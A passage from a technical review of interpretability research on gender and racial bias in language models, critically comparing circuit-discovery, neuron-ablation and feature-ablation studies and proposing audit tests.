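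The choice of replacement is a more serious problem. "Consider yourself liberals. We are so" becomes "Consider yourself abc. We are so". Both prompts contain "we", so any edge that responds only to that word drops out of the ranking. The remaining edges respond to the named identity and may have little to do with the difference between "us" and "them". The researchers' other corruption, which swaps "we" for "they", would have isolated that difference.

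It is also unclear whether the next-word score reflects the bias. Prama and colleagues define a higher difference score as meaning more positive completions, but their published scores are higher for "they" than for "we" in all four models (0.293 versus 0.277 in GPT-2 Small, for example). Prama and colleagues may have reversed the sign for "they" without saying so. The bias does appear in longer text. In 75 pairs of 30-token continuations per model, average sentiment ranged from 0.222 to 0.228 after "we" and from 0.119 to 0.168 after "they".

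### How far the new study corrects the old one

Prama and colleagues also conclude that bias is localised, because removing the top 5% of edges lowered the "EAP score" by about 90% or more in most cases. That score is an estimate of how much the edges matter, so its steep fall shows that the estimates are concentrated in a few edges, but the bias itself may not be. When the researchers patched the top 5% of edges and measured the bias directly, it fell by only 5.66% in GPT-2 Small, 15.04% in GPT-2 Large, 27.07% in Llama 2 and 35.48% in Llama 3.

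The comparison with random edges is the most useful part of the study. The random edges were all highly active, which makes them a harder baseline to beat than edges chosen regardless of activity. The table shows the results of patching 1% of edges. HellaSwag asks a model to choose a sensible ending for a short description.

| Model | Fall in bias, top edges | Fall in bias, random edges | Fall in HellaSwag, top edges | Fall in HellaSwag, random edges |
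|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.24% | 1.62% | 7.00% | 5.45% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.76% | 5.69% | 23.68% | 28.95% |
| Llama 2 | 26.41% | 6.27% | 64.23% | 65.57% |
| Llama 3 | 35.60% | 9.88% | 53.98% | 50.44% |

Patching the top edges lowered the score two to four times as much as patching random ones. This supports the weaker claim that EAP finds edges that influence the score more than others do, although the researchers give no range for the random results. Patching ten times as many edges in the two Llama models did not lower bias further.

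Patching random edges damaged performance on HellaSwag and CoLA about as much as patching the top edges did. This is the damage one would expect from patching that many active edges, whatever they do. It is a good reason not to remove bias this way, but it is not evidence of a particular connection between stereotypes and grammar. Both teams draw a different conclusion from these side effects, and Prama and colleagues describe bias and language ability as entangled, meaning that they depend on the same edges.

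Patching 1% of edges in Llama 3 raised perplexity on ordinary text by over 100,000, so the model could barely predict text. Yet patching random edges raised perplexity by about 300,000 while lowering the bias score by less than 10%. The intervention was probably much milder on the bias prompts, where only the identity changes. Some of the perplexity figures also need checking, because independent measurements would be very unlikely to end in the same five digits. With 5% of the top edges patched, the increases were 24,092.63 in GPT-2 Large, 35,092.63 in Llama 2 and 47,092.63 in Llama 3.

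The results on further training partly confirm the earlier ones. After training on Shakespeare, Llama 2 kept only 2% of its 300 top edges for "we", and GPT-2 Large kept 10% of its top edges for "they". GPT-2 Small kept about 90%, although Chandna and colleagues had reported noticeable changes in that model too. Neither team measured how much the top edges vary between two samples of prompts when the model is unchanged, so some of the instability may come from the ranking.

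The two studies also differ on layers. In Llama 2, Prama and colleagues found most of the top edges between layers 16 and 23, and Chandna and colleagues name none of those layers. Since the prompts, scores and corruptions all differ, both findings could be right for their own prompts. But an auditor couldn't use either one to decide where to look for a new stereotype.

### Comparisons with many random draws

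Random controls have also cast doubt on attention heads that researchers select for bias. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) compared removing sets of such heads with removing ten random draws that had the same number of heads in each layer. None of the selected sets lowered the rate of unfair answers relative to the random draws. Results from the draws ranged from 0.641 to 1.000, so a comparison with only one could easily have been misleading. The same kind of experiment reliably disrupted refusal, which suggests that the method can detect an effect when there is one.

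In one test, removing attention heads appeared to lower unfairness by 0.127, but 31% of the output was too garbled to classify, and the scoring had counted it as fair. A bias audit should therefore report how many answers are still readable after an intervention.

Selecting the right parts of a model can still help. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) intervened on selected neurons in Llama 3.1 and compared the results with 50 random selections for each kind of stereotype. Intervening on the selected neurons brought the model closer to choosing stereotyped and non-stereotyped sentences equally often, and preserved more of its language ability, than intervening on random ones. This was true for every category except professions, which studies of gender bias have used most since GPT-2.

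## Separating bias from knowledge about social groups

A model needs to know what "queen" means to continue "The queen laughed because" with "she", but continuing "The nurse laughed because" with "she" relies on a stereotype. Finding the parts of a model that process gender is therefore not enough to show bias. Chandna et al. and Prama et al. both measured how much language ability a model lost when they corrupted its edges, but not whether it still used "she" for the queen.

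### Circuits for stereotypes and for facts

Veloso and Schütze built GKnow to compare gender bias with knowledge about gender. Each prompt has a subject that states or suggests a gender, and a word for the model to predict. Either can be a pronoun, an explicit gender word such as "female", a name, a noun whose meaning includes gender, or a stereotyped term. Pairing each kind of subject with each different kind of predicted word gives 20 subsets. The circuit analysis focuses on the eight below (predicted words in italics), because the models gave the expected word a very low probability in the other subsets.

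| Subject | Predicting a pronoun | Predicting a gender word |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | – | She identifies as *female* |
| Gender word | The woman is nice, isn't *she* | – |
| Name | Mary is nice, isn't *she* | Mary identifies as *female* |
| Gendered noun | The sister is nice, isn't *she* | The sister identifies as *female* |
| Stereotyped term | The nurse is nice, isn't *she* | The nurse identifies as *female* |

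For each subset, the researchers ranked edges with EAP-IG and added them 10,000 at a time until the circuit reached at least 80% faithfulness. Each addition was less than 1% of the edges in either Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 7B. They report that the circuits for stereotyped and factual subjects overlapped heavily.

They also measured cross-task faithfulness, or how faithful one subset's circuit is on another subset's prompts. In Llama, circuits for predicting gender words averaged 77.2% on gender-word prompts and 72.9% on pronoun prompts. Circuits found with gendered nouns transferred best, and those found with names worst. The circuit for "The nurse identifies as *female*" reached 100% on "She identifies as *female*", higher than the circuit found on the "She" prompts themselves. A circuit for a stereotype was therefore sufficient for a factual task that starts from a pronoun. Veloso and Schütze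 conclude that factual and stereotypical gender are severely entangled.

The choice of corrupted prompts probably exaggerates this entanglement. The corrupted version of a prompt about a nurse replaces "nurse" with "male", or with another masculine noun if the lengths don't match. Suppose the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he" is 1 after "nurse", 0 after "person" and −5 after "male". The "nurse" and "male" prompts then differ by 6, but only 1 of that comes from the stereotype. A circuit that only detects the factual gender of "male" could raise the score from −5 to 0, giving a faithfulness of 5/6, or 83%. It would pass the 80% threshold without containing any of the stereotype. Replacing "nurse" with "person" would isolate the stereotype better.

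The stereotype may also have been weak for some subjects. Llama gave "she" an average probability of 14.6% after subjects with a feminine stereotype, but gave "he" 55.1% after subjects with a masculine one. The researchers kept prompts even when the model did not prefer the expected word. Part of what they measured may therefore be a general preference for "he".

### Ablating the neurons behind a stereotype

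The neuron experiments avoid the problem with corrupted prompts because Veloso and Schütze ranked neurons by gradually raising each one from zero to its normal value. They prompted the models directly for the gender of a stereotyped subject, as in "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:". They either set the 50 highest-ranked neurons to zero or fixed them at their average values. The table shows how often the models preferred the expected word over the opposite gender and a neutral word.

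| Model | 50 top neurons | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unchanged | 78.8% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zeroed | 52.5% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Set to average | 68.8% | 98.9% |
| OLMo 7B | Unchanged | 77.5% | 98.9% |
| OLMo 7B | Set to average | 61.3% | 73.1% |

In OLMo, the intervention reduced factual gender choices more than stereotyped ones. Stereotyped choices fell by 16 points, so a test of the stereotype alone might have made the intervention look successful. In Llama, setting the neurons to their average values lowered stereotyped choices by 10 points and factual ones by only about 1, which looks much more selective. The percentages suggest that the test used 80 stereotyped prompts, so the 10-point drop amounts to eight prompts.

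Among the three words compared, zeroing the neurons in Llama shifted probability from both gendered words to the neutral one. The stereotyped word's share fell from 67.7% to 47.0% and the opposite word's from 28.9% to 23.8%, while the neutral word's rose from 3.4% to 29.2%. These neurons therefore seem to favour gendered words in general. That would explain the harm to factual answers, and it also means the ranking may have missed whatever links nurses to women.

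Zeroing random neurons had no significant effect. Veloso and Schütze also zeroed 50 neurons that appeared only in the ranking for stereotyped subjects, but this didn't change any of Llama's preferred words. Some of the shared neurons act close to the output. One in OLMo's layer 31 lowers the logits of "she", "her" and "woman" and ranked highly for pronouns after both factual and stereotyped subjects. The model has to produce the same words in both cases, so some overlap at that stage is to be expected.

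The damage extended to grammar. Zeroing five neurons in OLMo reduced the number of personal pronouns among the ten most probable next words from 308 to 130, summed over prompts about stereotyped subjects that call for a pronoun. Base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344, although a verb can't sensibly follow a prompt such as "The nurse is nice, isn't".

Veloso and Schütze caution against using unfiltered neuron ablation as the only way to remove gender bias. The results support that advice but don't rule out a more selective intervention, since the components that connect a profession to a gender could be separate from those that produce the pronoun.

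### Recognising a name and stereotyping a profession

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, looked for a more selective intervention using autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model lists of eight items and asked it to write a race or gender label after each. To test recognition, they used names and scored the labels against the race or gender recorded for each of 400 names. They also used professions to test for stereotypes, since a profession such as "engineer" has no race or gender.

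They ranked the features in two ways and took the top 100 per layer from each ranking:

- by attribution, an estimate of each feature's effect on the probability of the label
- by correlation between the feature's activation and a demographic label

They also tried two smaller selections: the features on both lists, and the attribution features that were not on the correlation list.

They then zeroed the selected features at the last token of each item. For professions, the bias score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's labels and an equal split. If P(c) is the share of label c and there are k possible labels,

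bias = Σ P(c) · ln(P(c) / (1/k))

A profession scores 0 if the model labels it female half the time and ln 2 (about 0.693) if the model always labels it female. The table shows the average over 41 professions.

| Task | Features zeroed | Name accuracy | Profession bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | None | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race | Names, by attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race | Names, by correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
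| Race | Names, on both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Race | Professions, by correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| Gender | None | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender | Names, by attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Gender | Names, by correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |

For race, zeroing the attribution features lowered measured bias by 34% and name accuracy by 2 points. This is the study's best evidence that stereotyping can be separated from recognition. A model that chose labels at random would also have a low bias score, but it couldn't have kept its name accuracy. Bias fell sharply for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters.

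The race scores may not follow the published formula. With four labels and natural logarithms, the bias score can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39, but one average in the table is 1.784. If the researchers used base-2 logarithms for race, the percentage changes would still be correct.

The gender result is much weaker than the paper's description of successful debiasing suggests. The unmodified model scored 0.686, almost the maximum, which means it gave nearly every profession the same gender every time. After the intervention, the score was still 93% of the maximum. The stereotype hardly changed for 38 of the 41 professions. The scores for the other three, cook, CEO and supervisor, fell by 0.59, 0.54 and 0.54, which accounts for 0.041 of the 0.042 fall in the average score.

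### Where removing features failed

Shan and Mueller also asked the model to assign education levels to professions, using US labour statistics as the reference instead of an equal split. Zeroing the attribution features raised the bias score by 75.5%, and the model defaulted to "Bachelor" for many professions. For example, it labelled 75% of counselors "Master" and the rest "Bachelor" before the intervention, but 86% "Bachelor" and 14% "High school" afterwards.

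Zeroing the correlation features lowered the education score by 30.7%, but this may not be an improvement. The model had labelled every lawyer "Doctoral", and afterwards it labelled 29% of them "Bachelor". In the United States, lawyers generally need a law degree taken after a bachelor's, so the lower score seems to reflect some loss of knowledge. Education is a poor test of stereotypes because many professions require a particular level.

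The selected features also may not be specific to the bias they were chosen for. Zeroing the education features chosen by attribution lowered gender bias by almost 10%, more than the 6% from zeroing features chosen for gender. Many of the top features respond to dates, programming code or technical language. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and associates competence with certain groups. The features might instead help the model follow the strict list format. None of the four selections was random, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

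Zeroing attribution features also raised the perplexity of the output by 30% on average, and by 70.5% for gender and professions. When the researchers asked for the label before the item, every race intervention increased racial bias, so even those that worked in the original format had not removed the stereotype from the model.

Zeroing attribution features gave more encouraging results on the ordinary sentences of Winogender, which test whether the model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of the 720 sentences, the pronoun conflicts with the stereotype for the profession. Accuracy on those 240 rose from 69.6% to 79.6%, while overall accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.4%. The whole gain came from those 240 sentences, and accuracy on the other 480 fell slightly. But zeroing the features on both lists also raised accuracy on the 240, to 78.3%, although it had not reduced gender bias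 on the profession lists, so zeroing a random set of features might have helped too.

### Do the two studies contradict each other?

Veloso and Schütze conclude that bias and knowledge are entangled, while Shan and Mueller describe them as independent mechanisms. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do. The strongest evidence for independence concerns race, which GKnow doesn't cover. On gender, Shan and Mueller preserved recognition but left most of the stereotype in place.

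The studies also test different kinds of knowledge. Shan and Mueller checked whether the model could still recognise names, but not whether it could still identify a queen as a woman. In GKnow, circuits found using names performed worst on other kinds of gender prompt. Names may therefore be the easiest kind of gender knowledge to preserve while changing how a model treats professions.

The studies also intervened on different units in different models. A neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so zeroing it may remove both a stereotype and a fact even if separate features represent them. Someone could test this by zeroing autoencoder features in Gemma and measuring the effect on GKnow's prompts. Until then, I would treat separating bias from knowledge as plausible for race and largely untested for gender.

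### Does reasoning text change the bias or only the answer?

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this reduces gender bias in five models. It uses multiple-choice questions with a stereotyped option, an option that goes against the stereotype, and a correct option such as "Cannot be determined".

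Adding "Let's think step by step" and the text the model then generated to the prompt raised accuracy on the BBQ benchmark from 43.2% to 76.1% in Llama 3 8B and from 64.5% to 94.8% in Mistral 7B. The effect on the three other models is unclear because the paper's tables disagree. For Qwen2.5 7B on BBQ, accuracy falls from 98.5% to 97.3% in one table and from 95.2% to 55.1% in another.

The researchers compared how much each attention head attended to the stereotyped and opposing words. Heads attended more to the word that matched the model's answer, and reasoning text generally made attention more even. They also trained small classifiers to predict the type of answer from the model's activations. These classifiers usually succeeded with or without reasoning text, even in layers where attention was fairly even. Pearman and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting has only a superficial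 effect and that gender bias remains in the internal representations.

The evidence can't establish this. The researchers measured attention after adding the model's chosen answer to the prompt, so heads may have been attending to the option the model had already chosen. According to the appendix, the classifiers used activations at the answer token, which would probably reveal the model's choice even if no stereotype had influenced it. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of leakage is possible. They did not intervene on any component, and they report the internal analysis only for the Qwen2.5 models and QwQ, not for the two models whose answers clearly improved on BBQ.

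Reasoning text changed the answers in some models, but it is unknown whether the text also changed the computation behind a stereotype. An auditor could find a stereotype circuit while the model answers without reasoning text, then ablate that circuit both with and without the text. If ablation changed far fewer answers when the text was present, the model would seem to rely less on that circuit after reasoning.

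A model's reasoning is also weak evidence that it is fair. Pearman and colleagues labelled 257 reasoning texts by hand and used classifiers to label another 27,308. Coherent reasoning was about equally common before biased and unbiased answers. Explicitly biased statements appeared only on the one benchmark released after the models' training data ended, which may mean the models had learned how to answer the older ones.

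### An earlier success with an easier task

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed gender from a classifier much more completely in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained the classifier, built on Pythia 70M, to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone.

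The researchers found a circuit of 67 autoencoder features and read examples of text that activated each one. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession and zeroed them. The table gives results on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. "Gender" is how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, where 50% means no relationship.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
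|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features zeroed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features zeroed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In this setting, intervening on features clearly worked better than intervening on neurons, even though the researchers used labels from the balanced data to choose the neurons but not the features.

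The task was easier than removing a stereotype from a chat model because the classifier had only two possible answers, and gender was irrelevant to both by design. A person could discard any feature connected with gender without deciding whether it represented a stereotype or a fact. Marks and colleagues also had no reason to preserve the model's ability to choose the right pronoun for a queen, and they did not test it. In a chat model, the same intervention would count as a failure if answers to questions about queens and kings matched their gender only 54% of the time.

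### Three tests to run together

An auditor who claims to have found the source of a gender stereotype should run the following tests before and after the intervention.

| Test | Example | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | "The nurse laughed because" and "The pilot laughed because" | The difference between the two shrinks |
| Factual gender | "The queen laughed because" and "The king laughed because" | The correct pronoun stays just as likely |
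| General ability | Ordinary text, grammar, reasoning questions and full answers | Performance stays the same |

Comparing two professions helps to separate the stereotype from a general preference for "he":

stereotype = ln(P(she) / P(he)) after "nurse" − ln(P(she) / P(he)) after "pilot"

If the model favours "he" by the same factor after every profession, that factor cancels. As with other log-ratios, the auditor should also record the probability of "they".

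The factual test should include sentences where fact and stereotype conflict, such as "The male nurse laughed because". If the model still prefers "she", the stereotype is overriding the stated gender. If the model answers all 300 of 300 factual prompts correctly after the intervention, its true error rate on such prompts is probably below 1%.

All three tests need the usual comparison with random parts from the same layers. Repeating them at several intervention strengths also helps, since a weak intervention may preserve knowledge only because it does very little.

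Race has no close equivalent of "queen", because a name is only statistical evidence of a person's race. A fairer test of knowledge would state the person's race in a passage and later ask for it. BBQ already has about 2,800 similar questions for gender, in which the context supplies the answer. Those questions would also expose a model that had learned to answer "Cannot be determined" to everything. These tests would not show how the model uses a person's gender or race in a decision such as whom to hire.

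## How the findings change with prompts, tasks and models

An auditor who repeats a circuit search seldom gets exactly the same edges. The new search may use different examples or wording, another task to represent the behaviour, or a newer version of the model. It matters which of these caused the change. If the edges differ only because of the examples, the auditor needs more prompts. If they differ because of the wording, the model may produce the behaviour in several ways, and more prompts with the original wording would never reveal the others.

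### Measuring the overlap between two circuits

Researchers usually compare circuits by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 400 edges each and share 100, together they contain 400 + 400 − 100 = 700 different edges, so

Jaccard index = 100 / 700 ≈ 0.14

Each circuit then shares a quarter of its edges with the other. The index, J, is lower than the fraction of edges shared, which is 2J / (1 + J) for two circuits of equal size. An index of 0.5 means they share two thirds of their edges, and 0.8 means they share 89%.

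An index of 0.14 is still far above chance. Two random sets of 400 edges from the 32,491 in GPT-2 Small would share about five, which gives an index of 0.006. A difference in size also limits the index. A circuit with 10 edges and one with 28 can't score above 10/28, or 0.36, even if the larger contains the smaller.

The index counts edges without regard to what they do. Two circuits could share no edges and still deliver the same signal to the same later component. A low index therefore means that an auditor can't reuse the list of edges, but the model may still compute the behaviour in the same way. The auditor can test whether it does by running each circuit on the other's prompts and measuring F.

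### A new sample of the same prompts

Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, much like an average from a survey. They ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. Their tasks were the name task (Mary, John and the apple), subject–verb agreement, and completing a range of years such as "from the year 1142 to the year 11". They varied the prompts in three ways:

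- Bootstrap resampling draws prompts at random from the original set and allows repeats, so each new set contains about 63% of the original prompts.
- New datasets come from a program that generates prompts for the task.
- Paraphrases replace the prompts with reworded versions.

The table shows the average Jaccard index between circuits for the five combinations of model and task that they tested in all three ways.

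| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Names, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Names, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues report averages of 0.561, 0.790 and 0.799. Only the first two include subject–verb agreement, which they did not paraphrase. That task raises the bootstrap average partly because its circuits in GPT-2 Small overlapped perfectly, with an index of 1.00. On the original prompts, GPT-2 Small's circuit for the task had a single edge.

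Many of the other circuits were also tiny, and some barely reproduced the behaviour. The search stopped adding edges once they formed a path from input to output, whether or not they reproduced the behaviour. On the name task in Llama 3.2 1B, the seven-edge circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 65% of prompts. The low overlap in the Llama models may therefore be weak evidence about larger circuits that do reproduce the behaviour. GPT-2 Small's name circuit is better evidence because it had 20 edges and its answer differed from the full model's on 11% of prompts. Its bootstrap index of 0.67 means that two such circuits would share about 16 of their 20 edges.

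Some of the instability comes from the gradient estimates. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, EAP's edge scores varied more across prompts, relative to their average, than the exact effects of ablating the same edges did.

Search settings can also change the circuit, even when the prompts stay the same. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG found 28 edges for the year task and another found 10. The index between them was 0.086, which corresponds to three shared edges. Yet the two circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts. An auditor who changed both the prompts and the settings wouldn't be able to tell which had changed the circuit.

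*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reduces the effect of resampling with a new way of scoring edges, called CEAP. As Arora and colleagues pointed out, EAP-IG doesn't account for activations that change unevenly between the corrupted and clean prompts. CEAP corrects this. Suppose an activation changes by 2 in the first of five steps and then stays the same, while the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 in the other four. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, giving 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by the gradient at that step and adds the results, giving 2 × 1 = 2.

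Researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the circuits found in each pair of samples. Across two GPT-2 and two Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, CEAP's circuits generally overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. This makes CEAP worth trying in an audit, although none of the tasks involved refusal or bias.

### Did paraphrasing change the circuits?

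In all five comparisons published by Méloux and colleagues, paraphrasing the prompts left the circuits more alike than bootstrap resampling did. The figures are the same in the October 2025 preprint and in the later version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Later papers cite the work for a strong effect of paraphrasing, but the figures don't support their descriptions. Wu and colleagues write that paraphrased prompts can yield "dramatically different circuits", and Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, write that the circuits "change markedly".

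The two tests probably started from different prompts, so they also don't show that wording matters less than sampling. Méloux and colleagues used both a ready-made dataset and a program that generates new prompts. On the name task in Llama 3.2 1B, the circuits disagreed with the model on 65% of the original prompts and 66% after bootstrapping, but on 15% with new datasets and 16% with paraphrases. Bootstrapping can't explain that difference, since the error was already high before it. The paraphrases seem to be reworded versions of the generated prompts, on which the circuits worked better.

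The new datasets are therefore the fairer comparison for the paraphrases, and the average indices in that comparison are close (0.75 and 0.80). In this study, rewording the prompts changed the circuits about as much as generating new prompts did. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers made the paraphrases, and replacing a word or two would be a much milder test than changing the sentence structure.

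### Templates that use different edges

The experiments by Wu and colleagues are better evidence that wording matters. They generated prompts from templates, which are sentences with slots for the words that vary. For each task, they took 1,000 prompts from several templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt, instead of one for the whole set. They chose a circuit size at which faithfulness was, on average, within 0.2 of its ideal value of 1.

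For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in the name and year tasks, and in Pythia 160M.

This can cause problems when changing a model's behaviour. In one case, the researchers found a circuit on one prompt and patched it to encourage plural verbs on another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. An engineer who strengthened refusal through a circuit found with one kind of wording would need to check that refusal didn't weaken with another.

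These results are compatible with the stable paraphrase circuits. If every dataset contains a similar mixture of templates, each edge's average score can stay about the same across datasets, even though individual prompts use different edges.

A stable average can still describe a model poorly. For example, the model might use edges 1 and 2 for template A but edges 3 and 4 for template B.

| Edge | Score on template A | Score on template B | Average |
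|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

An auditor who keeps the two edges with the highest averages gets edges 1 and 3, which is half of each route. If each route needs both of its edges, this circuit works on neither template. Keeping all four edges gives a circuit that works on both, but it is twice as large as the route the model uses on any one prompt, and it doesn't show that the routes are alternatives. Averaging can also remove an edge that matters for both templates, because scores of 6 on one and −6 on the other average to 0.

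Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because nobody can test every template. I think this goes beyond their evidence. The agreement templates formed two groups rather than one per template, so a model might have a manageable number of routes. The detailed results also come from small models and artificial tasks. But auditors currently can't reliably predict which templates belong together, so they have to test each one.

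Training a model with most of its weights set to zero produces smaller circuits. In the sparse models that Wu and colleagues tested, circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, and so did circuits for different tasks. This suggests that the models may have reused the same parts for several purposes, rather than being forced by their smaller circuits to use one mechanism for every template.

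Comparing templates one prompt at a time can produce extreme faithfulness values. On one agreement prompt, a circuit with 31 edges had a faithfulness within 0.27 of the ideal, but some larger circuits were off by about 80. Wu and colleagues trace such values to prompts on which the clean and corrupted scores barely differ, because faithfulness divides by that difference. If the scores differ by 0.1 and the circuit misses by 2, faithfulness is off by 20. This problem would often arise in a bias audit, since many professions produce only a small gap between "he" and "she". Averaging the scores over a template's prompts before dividing avoids most of the problem.

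### What Certified Circuits guarantees

Anani and colleagues use resampling to provide a mathematical guarantee. Their method deletes each prompt from the dataset with a fixed probability *p*, runs an existing circuit search method on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as in the circuit if the component appears in more than a chosen share τ of the resulting circuits, such as 95%, and as out if it is absent from more than that share. The method abstains on all other components and leaves them out of the final circuit.

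The guarantee covers any combination of up to *r* changes to the dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p), rounded down

For *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this is ln(0.55) / ln(0.6) = 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. The method deletes the changed prompt in 60% of the runs, so the change cannot affect those runs. Even if the component disappeared from the other 40%, its share would fall only from 95% to 55%, still a majority. With two changed prompts, the method would delete both in only 36% of the runs, and the share could fall to 31%.

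But a share of 55% no longer passes the 95% threshold. Anani and colleagues state in their theorem that the decision about each certified component stays the same, but under their definitions a new run on the changed dataset could abstain on it. A safer reading is that a certified component can't switch from in the circuit to out of it. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the method estimates the shares from a finite number of runs.

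Covering more changes requires deleting more prompts. With the same threshold, a guarantee against five changes requires deleting about 89% of the dataset in each run, so an auditor who has 64 pairs of prompts would search for circuits with about seven pairs at a time. Anani and colleagues reach guarantees for up to 59 changes, which means deleting about 99% of the dataset, so the dataset must be large.

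The researchers tested language tasks only in GPT-2 Small, using EAP-IG to search for circuits, and ran the remaining tests on image classifiers. On the name task, the certified circuit contained 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG, and both answered every prompt correctly. On the year task, the circuits contained 1% and 4% of the edges. On a harder version of the name task with prompts unlike those used in the search, the certified circuit answered 91% of prompts correctly and the ordinary one 85%. These comparisons may somewhat overstate the method's advantage, since the researchers tuned *p* and τ for each language task and reported the best setting. They expect the method to extend to larger language models but have not tested it there.

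The guarantee helps answer the objection that a few odd prompts determined the result. It offers little protection against a change of wording, because rewriting 64 prompts in a new template counts as 64 changes. If all the original prompts use one template, the method will reliably certify edges that respond only to that template. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes to the corrupted prompt, the score or the model.

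### Which task stands for the behaviour

Even a simple ability can involve several circuits. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. For each subtask, Sun scored over 79,000 edges in Gemma 2 2B by the effect of ablating them. He then compared the edge rankings between subtasks, using a correlation that is 1 when the rankings are identical.

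When Sun linked subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families. One contained sums of two numbers with the same number of digits, and another contained sums in which the first number was longer. The model was better at some families than others. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20%, although the order makes no difference to a sum. An auditor who had studied only numbers of equal length would have described one family's circuit as the circuit for all addition.

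The number of families depends on the threshold for how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. At 0.4 there was only one family, and as the threshold approached 1, every subtask became its own family. Asking whether a model has one circuit for addition or five is therefore misleading without stating the threshold. The same applies to refusal, where directions for different categories ranged from nearly identical to nearly perpendicular, and to bias, where nationality and profession prompts shared almost no top edges.

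In a bias audit, the test instrument can change the result even when the model's answers stay the same. Kashif and colleagues scored the same completed answers with two instruments. Scores from the Llama judge showed more bias against North Koreans, while those from a list of hateful words showed more against Americans. An auditor who used only one of these instruments would have reported a definite direction of bias, but that direction would have depended on the instrument.

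### From pronouns to hiring decisions

Sentence completion also differs greatly from the decisions people worry about. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to invite job candidates to an interview. They found that a simple instruction not to discriminate, which earlier studies had suggested could remove bias from such decisions, failed once they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a requirement to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups.

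Part of such a change may come from how selective the model is. Suppose a candidate's name adds 0.5 to the log-odds of an interview. If the model would otherwise invite 97% of candidates, the name raises this to 98.2%, a gap of about 1 percentage point. If the model would otherwise invite 50%, the name raises this to 62%, a gap of 12 points. The effect on the log-odds is the same, but an audit would probably miss it if its prompts led the model to invite nearly everyone.

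The hiring gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. A pronoun test, in which models typically choose "she" after "nurse" and "he" after most other professions, would not have predicted this. There is no reason to expect that disabling the circuit behind those pronouns would shrink the hiring gaps.

Karvonen and Marks then used a simple artificial dataset to find directions in the models' activations associated with race and gender, and neutralised them while the models judged realistic applications. This usually brought the gap below 1%, and always below 2.5%, with little loss of general performance. The directions worked on prompts very different from those used to find them. Most of the edge lists in bias studies have not generalised this well.

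One possible reason is that many different edges can write to the same direction, so the edges may change with the wording while the direction stays useful. But the experiment studied activations rather than circuits, so it doesn't identify which components read a candidate's race or gender, or how they affect the decision. Someone would still have to search for edges on the same hiring prompts to find out whether the edges are stable.

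### A new version of the model

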